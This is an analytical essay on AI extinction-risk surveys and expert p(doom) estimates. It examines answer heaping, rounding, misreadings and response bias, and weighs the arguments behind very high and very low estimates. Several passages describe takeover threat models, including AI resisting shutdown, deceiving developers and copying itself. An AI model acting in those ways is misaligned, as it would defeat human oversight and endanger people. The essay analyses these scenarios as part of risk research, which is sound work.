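In everyday English, "it's fifty-fifty" can mean that two outcomes are equally likely, or just that the speaker has no idea. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that some people who answer 50% in surveys mean the second. Some participants wrote their probabilities in a blank space, while others marked them on a printed scale from 0% to 100%. The blank space produced more answers of 50. They concluded that people given the blank space sometimes wrote 50 to express the phrase "fifty-fifty", and that the scale reduced this by making people think in numbers.

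*Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) found other factors that make 50% answers more common. People gave 50% more often when asked about a single event than when asked what share of a group it would happen to, and more often when they felt they had little control over the event. Children and less educated adults also gave 50% more often.

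Round answers can badly distort the average for a rare disaster. In *Teen Expectations for Significant Life Events* (2000), Fischhoff and colleagues analysed a national survey in which around 3,500 American 15- and 16-year-olds estimated their chance of dying in the next year. The mean estimate was nearly 19%, but the true rate was below 0.1%. Many had answered 50%, and it is hard to believe they thought they were as likely to die as to survive.

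Researchers can also ask people what they meant. Bruine de Bruin and Katherine Carman (2012) asked 1,020 adults to estimate their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, then to say whether each number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50% than after giving other answers. The Health and Retirement Study has a similar follow-up question for people who answer 50%, and most of those asked it about their chances of living to 75 said they were just unsure.

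The ESPAI's general extinction question has most of the features that encourage answers of 50%. It asks about a single frightening event over which most respondents have little influence, and it lets them type any number. Although respondents can skip questions, on average 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it, so people without an opinion mostly gave a number anyway. But AI researchers are far more used to probabilities than teenagers are, and their median answer of 5% shows that most of them do not answer 50% when unsure.

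At most, roughly 80 to 130 respondents to the general question in 2023 could have answered 50% to mean "I don't know". Kauk reanalysed the 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, so at least 5% of respondents answered 70% or more. By the earlier estimates, between 11% and 15% answered 50% or above. That leaves between 6% and 10% of the sample who answered from 50% to just under 70%, and most of them probably wrote exactly 50.

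If all of these people meant "I don't know", their answers would make up between half and two thirds of the tail at 50% or above. The true share is probably much smaller, because some of them wrote 60% and some believe the odds are even. People answering 50% because they don't know could therefore explain much of the tail, but not the answers of 70% or more.

The easiest way to find out what a 50% answer means is to copy the follow-up question from the Health and Retirement Study and ask everyone who gives that answer whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are just unsure. It is too late to ask the 2023 respondents, but the open data allow an indirect check. People who write 50% to mean "no idea" have no reason to write less when the question adds "within the next 100 years", while those who believe in a 50% risk over all time should often go lower. If the share of exact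 50s is the same in both versions while the shares of 40% and 60% fall, that would suggest that people use 50% to mean "no idea". The test is weak because someone who believes in a 50% risk and expects the danger to come this century would also answer 50% to both versions.

Answers that mean "who knows" are harder to spot when a survey asks people to choose a range. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's median fell in the 40% to 60% range. Someone who wanted to say "who knows" would also tick that range, and the ranges hide any spike at exactly 50%.

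### 0% and 100%

Taken literally, 0% means that an event is impossible and 100% that it is certain. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows how strong a claim that is:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the event will happen})}{P(\text{evidence if it will not})}$$

A researcher who answers 0% but can describe an experiment that would worry them does not literally mean 0%, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose someone puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion, then sees evidence that is a million times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Their odds rise to one in a thousand, whereas odds of zero would stay at zero. For this reason, the statistician Dennis Lindley advised against ever assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that is not a matter of logic.

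Zeros are still common. In Kauk's reanalysis, the middle 90% of answers starts at 0%, so at least about one respondent in twenty answered zero or very close to it. In 2022, AI Impacts found that 25% of respondents answered zero on the five-outcome question. That format makes zeros more likely, because every point given to one outcome must be taken from another, and someone dividing 100% in steps of 5 or 10 cannot give an outcome 1%.

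Most zeros are probably rounded, as AI Impacts accepts. Rounding hardly affects the median or the mean, but it makes it hard to tell how low the sceptics' estimates are. A researcher who answers zero could think the risk is 0.4% or one in a billion, which is four million times smaller. The ESPAI data therefore don't show how many researchers put the risk below 0.1%, the level at which the superforecasters and the most worried experts differ so much. Rounding is also a problem for any average based on odds, because a single literal zero makes the whole average zero.

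An answer of 100% can be a rounded 96% or 99.7%, and in conversation people often say "a hundred percent" for emphasis. A researcher may answer 100% to express alarm, just as another may answer 0% to dismiss the question as silly. Either way, an answer of 100% is still evidence that the researcher thinks the risk is high, since someone who thought it was 10% would have no reason to choose 100% for emphasis.

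Some respondents may also have misunderstood the question. Another part of the 2023 survey asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade if inputs such as funding or researcher effort had each been halved. Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and took this as a sign that some people may have misread the question. That suspicion is reasonable, because hardly anyone could think that halving the funding would have stopped all progress. There is less reason to suspect a misreading when someone answers 0% on extinction, since many well-informed people do believe the probability is close to that.

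### Why the median doubled while the mean rose by two points

Heaping can make a median jump after a small shift in opinion, so the doubling of the general median between 2023 and 2024 does not necessarily mean that researchers became twice as worried. If 52 of 100 respondents answer 5% or less and 48 answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. If three people then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, while the mean rises by only 0.15 points.

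One can estimate where the median would be without the rounding by spreading each pile over the range of beliefs it probably stands for. Let $L$ be the lower edge of the range that contains the median, $w$ its width, $F$ the share of respondents below $L$, and $f$ the share in the pile. If beliefs are evenly spread within the range, the median is

$$m = L + \frac{0.5 - F}{f}\,w$$

In 2023, 53% of respondents to the general question answered less than 10%. If 20% answered 5%, as on the five-outcome question, and held beliefs between 2.5% and 7.5%, then $F$ is 0.33 and the median is about 6.8%. The best available figure for 2024 is the pooled one, in which 49% answered less than 10%. If 15% answered exactly 10% and held beliefs between 7.5% and 12.5%, the median is about 7.8%. If 10% to 25% of the sample gave each of these round answers, the estimated median rises by 0.8 to 2 points from 2023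 to 2024.

So the underlying median probably rose by one or two percentage points, in line with the two-point rise in the mean. The rise in the mean may be partly due to chance. Kauk gives the standard deviation of the 2023 answers as 23 points. If the 2024 answers were equally spread out and about half of the 1,489 respondents got the general version, the difference between the two means is about twice its standard error.

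Heaping can hide a change in opinion as easily as exaggerate one. On the five-outcome question, the median stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, although the share of respondents answering 10% or more fell by ten percentage points. That shift was much larger than the one that later doubled the median on the general question. The median would have stayed at 5% even if only 10% of respondents had answered 10% or more, as long as more than half still answered at least 5%. The share of answers at or above a fixed threshold tracks opinion over time better than the median does.

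### "At least 10%" or "greater than 10%"?

When many respondents give an answer that is also a reporting threshold, the difference between "at least" and "greater than" matters. In the abstract and results summary, Grace and colleagues say that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave *at least* a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In the section on the extinction questions, they say that between 41% and 51% estimated a *greater than* 10% chance. Respondents who answered exactly 10% belong only in the first count.

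The paper's own figures show that "at least 10%" is the correct wording. The 51% belongs to the loss-of-control question, whose median answer was 10%. If 51% of respondents had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%. A chart in the appendix labels the same shares "10% or higher", and AI Impacts writes "10% or more" in its summary.

The share of respondents who answered at least 10% could be much larger than the share who answered more than 10%. In the pooled 2024 figures from Portfolio, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more and 26% answered 25% or more. A quarter of the sample therefore answered at least 10% but less than 25%, a range where the popular answers are 10%, 15% and 20%. If 15% of the sample answered exactly 10%, the share above 10% would be 36%. A journalist could then accurately report either that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk or that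 just over a third see a risk above 10%.

Another table in the paper's appendix has a problem that neither wording solves. In it, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines put more than 10% on "extremely bad". The next table gives the same group's median as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. One of the two figures must be wrong or mislabelled. The 71% is more likely to be the mistake, because it would also require almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount to have answered above 10%.

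## Why do some experts sincerely give very high probabilities?

Some experts believe the risk is as high as 90% and have explained why at length; rounding and the answer format cannot turn a low estimate into an answer that high. The best known of these experts are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. The paper *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate of p(doom), a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, as almost 100%.

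### Catastrophe as the default

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all mental work.

Yudkowsky and Soares start with how developers make AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and they cannot tell from those numbers what goals it will pursue later. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the system will probably end up with goals that nobody intended. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who had many children but produced people who use contraception.

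Almost any goal would give a superintelligence reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Safety researchers call this "instrumental convergence". A superintelligence could kill everyone by using up what people need to live. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to win any conflict, as a chess program beats a person who cannot predict its moves. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but they could not study a failure that killed everyone.

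In this argument, disaster happens unless people prevent it, and prevention requires several separate achievements. Researchers would have to learn how to give an AI the goals they intend. Their method would have to work the first time on a system more capable than any they had tested. Every developer able to build such a system would have to use the method, and governments would have to stop anyone who refused. If survival depends on five conditions like these, and each has a 63% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 10%. Someone can therefore estimate a 90% risk while thinking that each condition will probably hold if the earlier ones do.

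The book's claim applies only if someone builds a superintelligence, which its authors want governments to ban. A reader who accepts the whole argument but thinks a lasting ban has a 20% chance should answer about 80% when a survey asks for the overall risk.

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* objects that the book mostly ignores the differences between evolution and the training of AI. One difference is that developers can test a system during training and change course, which evolution could not do. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. If disaster requires the pessimistic answer to all three, a 90% risk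 requires about 97% confidence in each, whereas moderate doubts about five safeguards were enough to produce the same 90%.

### Catastrophe as a chain of steps

People who give very low numbers usually start from the opposite default. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so they expect people to survive AI too unless a series of things happens.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a well-known series of this kind in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

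| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that plans and acts on its own becomes feasible | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that is still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

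The probabilities of Carlsmith's six steps multiply to about 5%, although he gave four of them more than even odds. He later raised his estimate to above 10%. To reach one in a million with five steps, a person would have to give each about 6%. A very low answer therefore requires either a long chain or strong doubts about most of its steps.

Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own probabilities, including 0.00002% from the philosopher David Thorstad and more than 75% from Soares. Breaking the argument into a chain of steps makes it easier to reach a low probability, but someone who finds every step likely will still reach a high one.

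Sceptics also point to the record of earlier warnings. In the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) mentions Malthus's prediction of a population disaster, the Y2K computer bug, and Yudkowsky's past claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He adds that someone who is overconfident and repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

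The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem, and some of those dangers were real. Yudkowsky and Soares cite leaded petrol and Chornobyl as serious risks that people played down. Past failures are a good reason to distrust dated predictions, but they can't show that a new technology is safe.

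### Five steps at 80%

Suppose one person thinks disaster needs five things to go wrong, and gives each an 80% chance of going wrong. Another thinks survival needs five things to go right, and gives each an 80% chance of going right. If every probability already takes the earlier steps into account, their estimates of the risk are

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

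The person who expects every step to go wrong gives a lower risk than the person who expects every step to go right. Whether they treat disaster or survival as the outcome that needs explaining affects their estimates more here than how optimistic they are about the individual steps.

Other choices can change the result just as much. This table gives the probability of disaster under four sets of assumptions.

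| Assumption | Disaster needs all five steps | Survival needs all five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps at 80% | 33% | 67% |
| Ten independent steps at 80% | 11% | 89% |
| Five steps at 80% that happen together or not at all | 80% | 20% |
| Two independent routes, each with five steps at 80% | 55% | 45% |

The second row shows the total if someone splits each step in two but still answers 80% every time. A consistent person would answer about 89% for each half, which leaves the total unchanged. But partition dependence suggests that people will adjust too little, so a longer list will tend to push the total towards whatever the list's author considers the default.

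The third row is about linked steps. If an AI has already deceived its developers and copied itself elsewhere, it is more likely to defeat later attempts to stop it. Yudkowsky calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy" when someone multiplies the probabilities of many steps without raising the later ones to account for the earlier ones having happened. A common example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which multiplied six stages at roughly 50% each to give Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he then won. The same point can be used against Yudkowsky and Soares, because a world that has learned how to control its AI systems is probably one in which governments and companies take the danger seriously, which would make the later conditions for survival easier to meet.

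Alternative routes to disaster or safety explain the last row. A chain of events that ends in disaster may leave out other ways to reach it, such as misuse by a government. A list of things that must all go right may include safeguards that are not all necessary, because one can replace another. For example, monitoring might catch a badly trained system, or an early accident might frighten governments into acting.

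Each side can therefore accuse the other of choosing a structure that favours its conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they can predict the outcome without knowing the path to it, as with the chess program. This argument works if the AI is as far ahead of people as the program is of its opponent. Much of the sceptics' disagreement is about whether AI will get that far ahead before anyone can respond.

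Writing down the steps helps only if each step's probability comes from evidence about that step. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four probabilities and chooses values that match well-known experts' existing estimates. The paper describes these values as rough guesses, only vaguely linked to what those experts believe. Almost any total can be broken down in this way, so the breakdown adds no support for the total.

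### What months of debate changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the XPT had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, but neither side materially changed the other's views. This suggests that high answers don't come mainly from not having heard the sceptics' case. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. Apart from two much lower answers, their estimates for 2100 in the tournament's data ranged from roughly one in a thousand to near certainty.

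The XPT covered several other risks, so some readers suspected that its participants had spent too little time on AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project on AI alone, an "adversarial collaboration" in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project recruited 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "sceptics". The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

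| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, which included a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three revised their estimates in response to events, as people with sincere beliefs should. But the project had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most researchers who give similar numbers.

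Much of the project's work went into finding "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and it concentrated on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even the answer to this question was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The concerned group found questions about research on making AI safe most informative, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

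The groups agreed more closely on some questions than on their headline forecasts. The concerned gave a median probability of 88% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, the concerned gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. They differed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

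Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the disagreement:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant area;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction;
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

If these are treated as four steps that must all go badly, a person who gives each step 67% gets a total of 20%, and a person who gives each 19% gets about 0.12%. The participants did not give these step-by-step numbers, but the calculation shows how two people who differ by a factor of between three and four on each question can differ by a factor of almost 170 overall, even if neither has misunderstood anything.

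The two sides also reasoned differently about the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader who commented on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the online summary of the project, wrote that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's position left out an important point. That point, which came first in the concerned group's own account, was that survival "requires many things to go right". If the reader is right, the sceptics had not fully grasped the reasoning that makes very high probabilities seem natural, even after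 80 hours of work.

In a follow-up to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful relationship between the experts' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so accuracy so far doesn't favour either side. An expert who still gives a high probability after months of criticism is unlikely to have made a slip, but that doesn't make the answer correct, and the sceptics also kept their low answers through the same debates.

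### Are the people who give high answers better informed?

People who work on the safety of advanced AI often give probabilities well above the median for AI researchers. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people studying long-term AI risk at organisations including MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and received 44 replies. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and how likely it was that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. A drastic loss of value is a broader outcome than extinction, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from the ESPAI.

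Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. The most pessimistic respondent gave 98% to the question about research and 96% to the one about intentions. The respondent attributed the difference to a remote chance that developers would deliberately save only a small part of the future's value, in which case the AI would have done what they intended but most of the value would still be lost. This explanation shows that the high answers were deliberate, not typing errors. People who gave high probabilities were also more likely to add substantive comments, though many respondents at all levels described their numbers as uncertain or unstable.

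MIRI staff also gave much higher probabilities than respondents who worked elsewhere. Working there may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to work there. Either way, colleagues' answers are not independent evidence. The adversarial collaboration also suggests this, because one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

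Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than 10% to a claim similar to his question about research. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) gave more than 10%.

Some people suspect that activists inflate their numbers to attract attention. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that MIRI and the more moderate camp in AI safety both honestly believe what they say, but that each also thinks its own message is more persuasive. Public statements therefore can't show whether a number is sincere or tactical. Bensinger published the answers to his survey without names, so the person who wrote 98% had little to gain from exaggerating.

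A survey of 111 people in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides evidence about what worried and unworried experts know. Most were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, but did not ask for a probability of catastrophe. The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and believed we could always turn a misbehaving AI off. People in the other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

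The respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

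That goes further than the data support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Much of the correlation could come from the safety researchers, whose job involves both knowing the terms and worrying about the risks. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. Field gave participants a short text to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and found no clear change in their views afterwards. A reading of less than five minutes is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that information alone would make sceptics worried.

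Field's results count against the view that high estimates come from people who know nothing about the subject. The sceptics aren't simply ignorant either, since the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

### Who chooses to answer

A survey can contain many sincere high answers because people who hold such views are more likely to take part. The Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, is an extreme case, with a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. About 180 people had come to an evening lecture by Soares on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 who completed the survey before and after the lecture, eight were faculty members or academic researchers. The question also told them to assume that companies would go on developing AI largely unimpeded, which removes one of the main ways in which even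 Yudkowsky and Soares think people could survive.

The answer format makes the mean harder to interpret. People ticked one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and Kestin and Soares counted each tick as the midpoint of its range. The seven midpoints average exactly 50%, so random ticking would be expected to produce almost the same mean. It would also put 57% of people at 40% or above, the same share the study found.

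The repeat survey shows that the audience did not answer at random. About an hour later, 61% of people chose the same range, compared with about 14% expected by chance, though some may have remembered their first answer. Those who already knew the subject changed least. Of the people who had heard or read a great deal about it, 75% kept the same range, as did eight of the ten who called themselves experts. These seem to be real opinions, but they come from people who chose to spend an evening on the subject, so they are weak evidence of what AI researchers think.

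Critics make a milder version of the same charge against the ESPAI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many were written from the perspective of "AI doomers". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard.

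AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to respond, and a few people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. But it argues that few people leave because of the questions about extinction. Around 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. They can see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. Other differences in response rates may lower the reported risk. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate, and those who responded gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

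The median of 5% among respondents who had thought little about the subject protects the survey's overall median from the critics' charge, but it doesn't show how common very high estimates are in the profession. Let $s$ be the share of respondents who answer 50% or more, and suppose that people with such views are $r$ times as likely to respond as everyone else. Their share among all the researchers invited is then

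$$p = \frac{s}{s + r(1-s)}$$

If 15% of respondents gave high estimates ($s$), which is the rough figure for the general question in 2023, and people with high estimates were twice as likely to respond ($r = 2$), the true share is about 8%. With an overall response rate of 15%, this would require only that 28% of people with high estimates responded, compared with 14% of everyone else. The median would still be 5%.

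If 15% of respondents are in the high tail, the tenth of respondents with a particular interest in the subject could make up at most about two thirds of it. Their share is probably much smaller, because researchers who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject gave a median of only 5% for the worst of the five outcomes. A substantial part of the high tail may therefore come from people who have given the question little thought. Counting the answers of 50% or more at each level of prior thought in the anonymised 2023 data should show whether this is right.

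## How can a high answer be a mistake rather than a belief?

A researcher who types 80% may have misread the question, entered the intended number in the wrong box, or typed an arbitrary number to finish the survey. Some of these mistakes obscure the researcher's view more than others. Someone who overlooks the words "within the next 100 years" and types 80% still thinks that AI will probably cause a disaster at some point, while someone who fills in the outcome boxes in reverse order may think the opposite.

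The table lists the main misreadings. "Documented" means that researchers have found clear cases, "suspected" means that someone who ran a survey has seen signs of the mistake, and "possible" means only that a survey's wording or layout allows it.

| Misreading | What invites it | Effect on the answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooking an assumption | "Assume … that HLMI will at some point exist" | Too low | Possible |
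| Carrying that assumption into a later question | Extinction questions that follow questions about HLMI | Too high | Possible |
| Overlooking a time limit | "within the next 100 years" | Too high | Possible |
| Dividing 100% among several dates | Three dates in a row | Too low for later dates | Documented |
| Reporting that something could happen | "plausible", "could" | Too high | Possible |
| Counting any very bad outcome | "extremely bad", "disempowerment" | Too high | Suspected |
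| Counting only extinction | "existential catastrophe" | Too low | Suspected |
| Treating a share of people as a probability | "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" | Either way | Documented among analysts |
| Typing 0.5 to mean 50% | A box for a percentage | Too low | Possible |
| Typing the chance of survival | A single box | Too high for anyone below 50% | Possible |
| Filling in boxes in reverse order | Five outcomes listed from best to worst | Too high for optimists | Possible |

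### Conditions and periods

Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 40% chance of ending very badly if it does. The ESPAI's five-outcome question tells people to assume that HLMI will exist, so the researcher should put 40% on "extremely bad". If they overlook the assumption, they will put 20%.

The extinction questions near the end contain no such assumption, but by then respondents have answered several questions about HLMI. Leaving aside any danger from weaker AI, the same researcher should now answer 20%, but will answer 40% if they are still making that assumption. This mistake can turn a low estimate into a very high one only for people who think that HLMI would be deadly but will probably never exist. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance of existing, and a 90% chance of being fatal if it does, should answer 9% but might answer 90%. Few respondents can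 hold both views, since the combined forecast in Grace and colleagues gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible by 2047.

Readers can also overlook a condition in a question, for example if they compare the ESPAI's mean with the one in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and forget that the Harvard question assumed largely unimpeded AI development.

Someone who overlooks a question's time limit will give a higher answer, but never higher than the probability they believe for the whole future. Someone who answers the general question with only their own lifetime in mind will give a lower answer. The lower answers to the 100-year version in 2023 suggest that at least some respondents noticed the limit, but don't show how many missed it.

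The clearest evidence that AI researchers misread survey questions comes from the ESPAI's questions about dates. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the probability that AI would be able to do a task within 10, 20 and 50 years. These probabilities can't fall from one date to the next, because anything that happens within 10 years has also happened within 50. Yet Grace and colleagues removed 555 answers from 206 people (196 according to another passage in the paper) because the probabilities fell. That is about 7% of the people who answered these questions and 3% of the answers. They removed another 117 answers in which the probabilities added up to exactly 100, all from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

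Someone who answers 50%, 30% and 20% for the chance that a task becomes feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years has probably divided 100% among three periods: the first ten years, the next ten and the rest. Their answer for 50 years should then have been 100%, but the survey recorded 20%. The same mistake on a question about extinction by several dates, as in the XPT, would make the estimate for the last date too low.

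This error can't happen on the ESPAI's extinction questions, which ask for one number each, but its rate gives a rough idea of how often these respondents misread questions. If 3% of the 1,321 people who answered the general question misread it, that would be about 40 people. Even if all 40 answered 50% or more, they would make up only about a fifth of the high tail, estimated earlier at 15% of respondents. The true rate could be lower, because one box is easier to understand than three, or higher, because most misreadings of an extinction question produce an ordinary-looking number that no rule would remove.

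A few respondents admit to being confused when a survey lets them. In 2023, about 1,345 people rated each of eleven worrying scenarios, and between 2 and 22 of them chose "I don't understand" for each one. Roughly 650 people were asked about each of eleven traits of future AI systems, and between 2 and 18 chose that answer for each trait, so the share was never more than 3% in either set. The extinction questions asked for a typed number, so a confused respondent had to skip the question or guess.

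### "Plausible", "could" and "will"

In the early summer of 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked language technology researchers whether they agreed with statements about their field (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). One statement was that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI "could cause a catastrophe this century" at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents in the target group, who had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

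The 36% is the share of people who agreed with a statement containing two hedges, and it can't be converted into an average probability. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% can reasonably agree that such a catastrophe is plausible, because 1% is far too high to ignore, while a colleague who puts it at 5% can reasonably disagree if they use "plausible" for things they half expect.

The answer scale also loses information. It had four points, from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral middle, because Michael and colleagues wanted people to decide where they stood. They told respondents to choose "weakly agree" even if they only slightly preferred that side. People who could not judge had three other options, including one for a badly posed question. The 36% therefore combines people who are alarmed with people who lean slightly towards calling the idea plausible.

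The statement also covers different events from the ESPAI's questions. It includes more than extinction, because an all-out nuclear war might leave billions of survivors. But it concerns only decisions made by AI systems, so it leaves out a war or an engineered plague that people start with AI's help. A headline saying that a third of researchers expect AI to cause a nuclear-level disaster would overstate the claim, and a headline saying that they expect AI to cause extinction would also get the event wrong.

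The ESPAI's extinction questions ask what probability people put on AI advances *causing* the outcome, and they avoid the word "could". A hurried respondent might still answer whether the outcome is possible and enter a large number to mean "yes, definitely possible". Another might rate how serious it would be. Grace and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in the questions about how much concern each scenario deserved, since a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. Respondents who let severity raise their answers to the extinction questions would give too high a probability, though there is no direct evidence that anyone did.

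The word "causing" in the ESPAI's question is also ambiguous. If AI speeds up a military crisis that ends in nuclear war, one respondent might count it as a disaster caused by AI, while another might blame the governments. Both readings are reasonable, and the broader one gives a higher probability.

### Which catastrophe people have in mind

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed people who work on AI risk about the chance of an "existential catastrophe" due to AI. They defined this as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential, so a permanent dictatorship that everyone survives could count. They considered a catastrophe due to AI if AI was a significant factor and it would not have happened without AI. The 75 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23%.

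These numbers were lower than those Rob Bensinger collected at about the same time. They should have been higher, because Bensinger's two questions covered only certain causes and excluded most deliberate misuse. A co-author of the larger survey suggested that some respondents had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the definition on the page, because people often don't read clarifications. If so, the misreading lowered their answers, since extinction is only one of the outcomes in the definition.

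The suspicion is reasonable, but the co-author and Bensinger also discussed other possible causes of the gap. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 out of 43 in the larger survey. On the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, the MIRI staff averaged 80%. Without them and the people who named no employer, Bensinger's mean drops from 40% to 28%, fairly close to the larger survey's 23%, though the median is still 26% against 10%. The surveys also collected answers differently. Bensinger let people type a number, while the larger survey gave them a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought would make low answers look more normal.

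In the ESPAI, the opposite mistake is a bigger concern, because respondents can easily read "extremely bad" and "disempowerment" too broadly. AI Impacts found that some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and says it seems common for AI researchers to worry more about other problems. Many of these comments fit a correct reading of the questions, which also cover a lasting loss of human control. In those cases, it is the reader who makes the mistake, by reporting the answer as a "risk of extinction".

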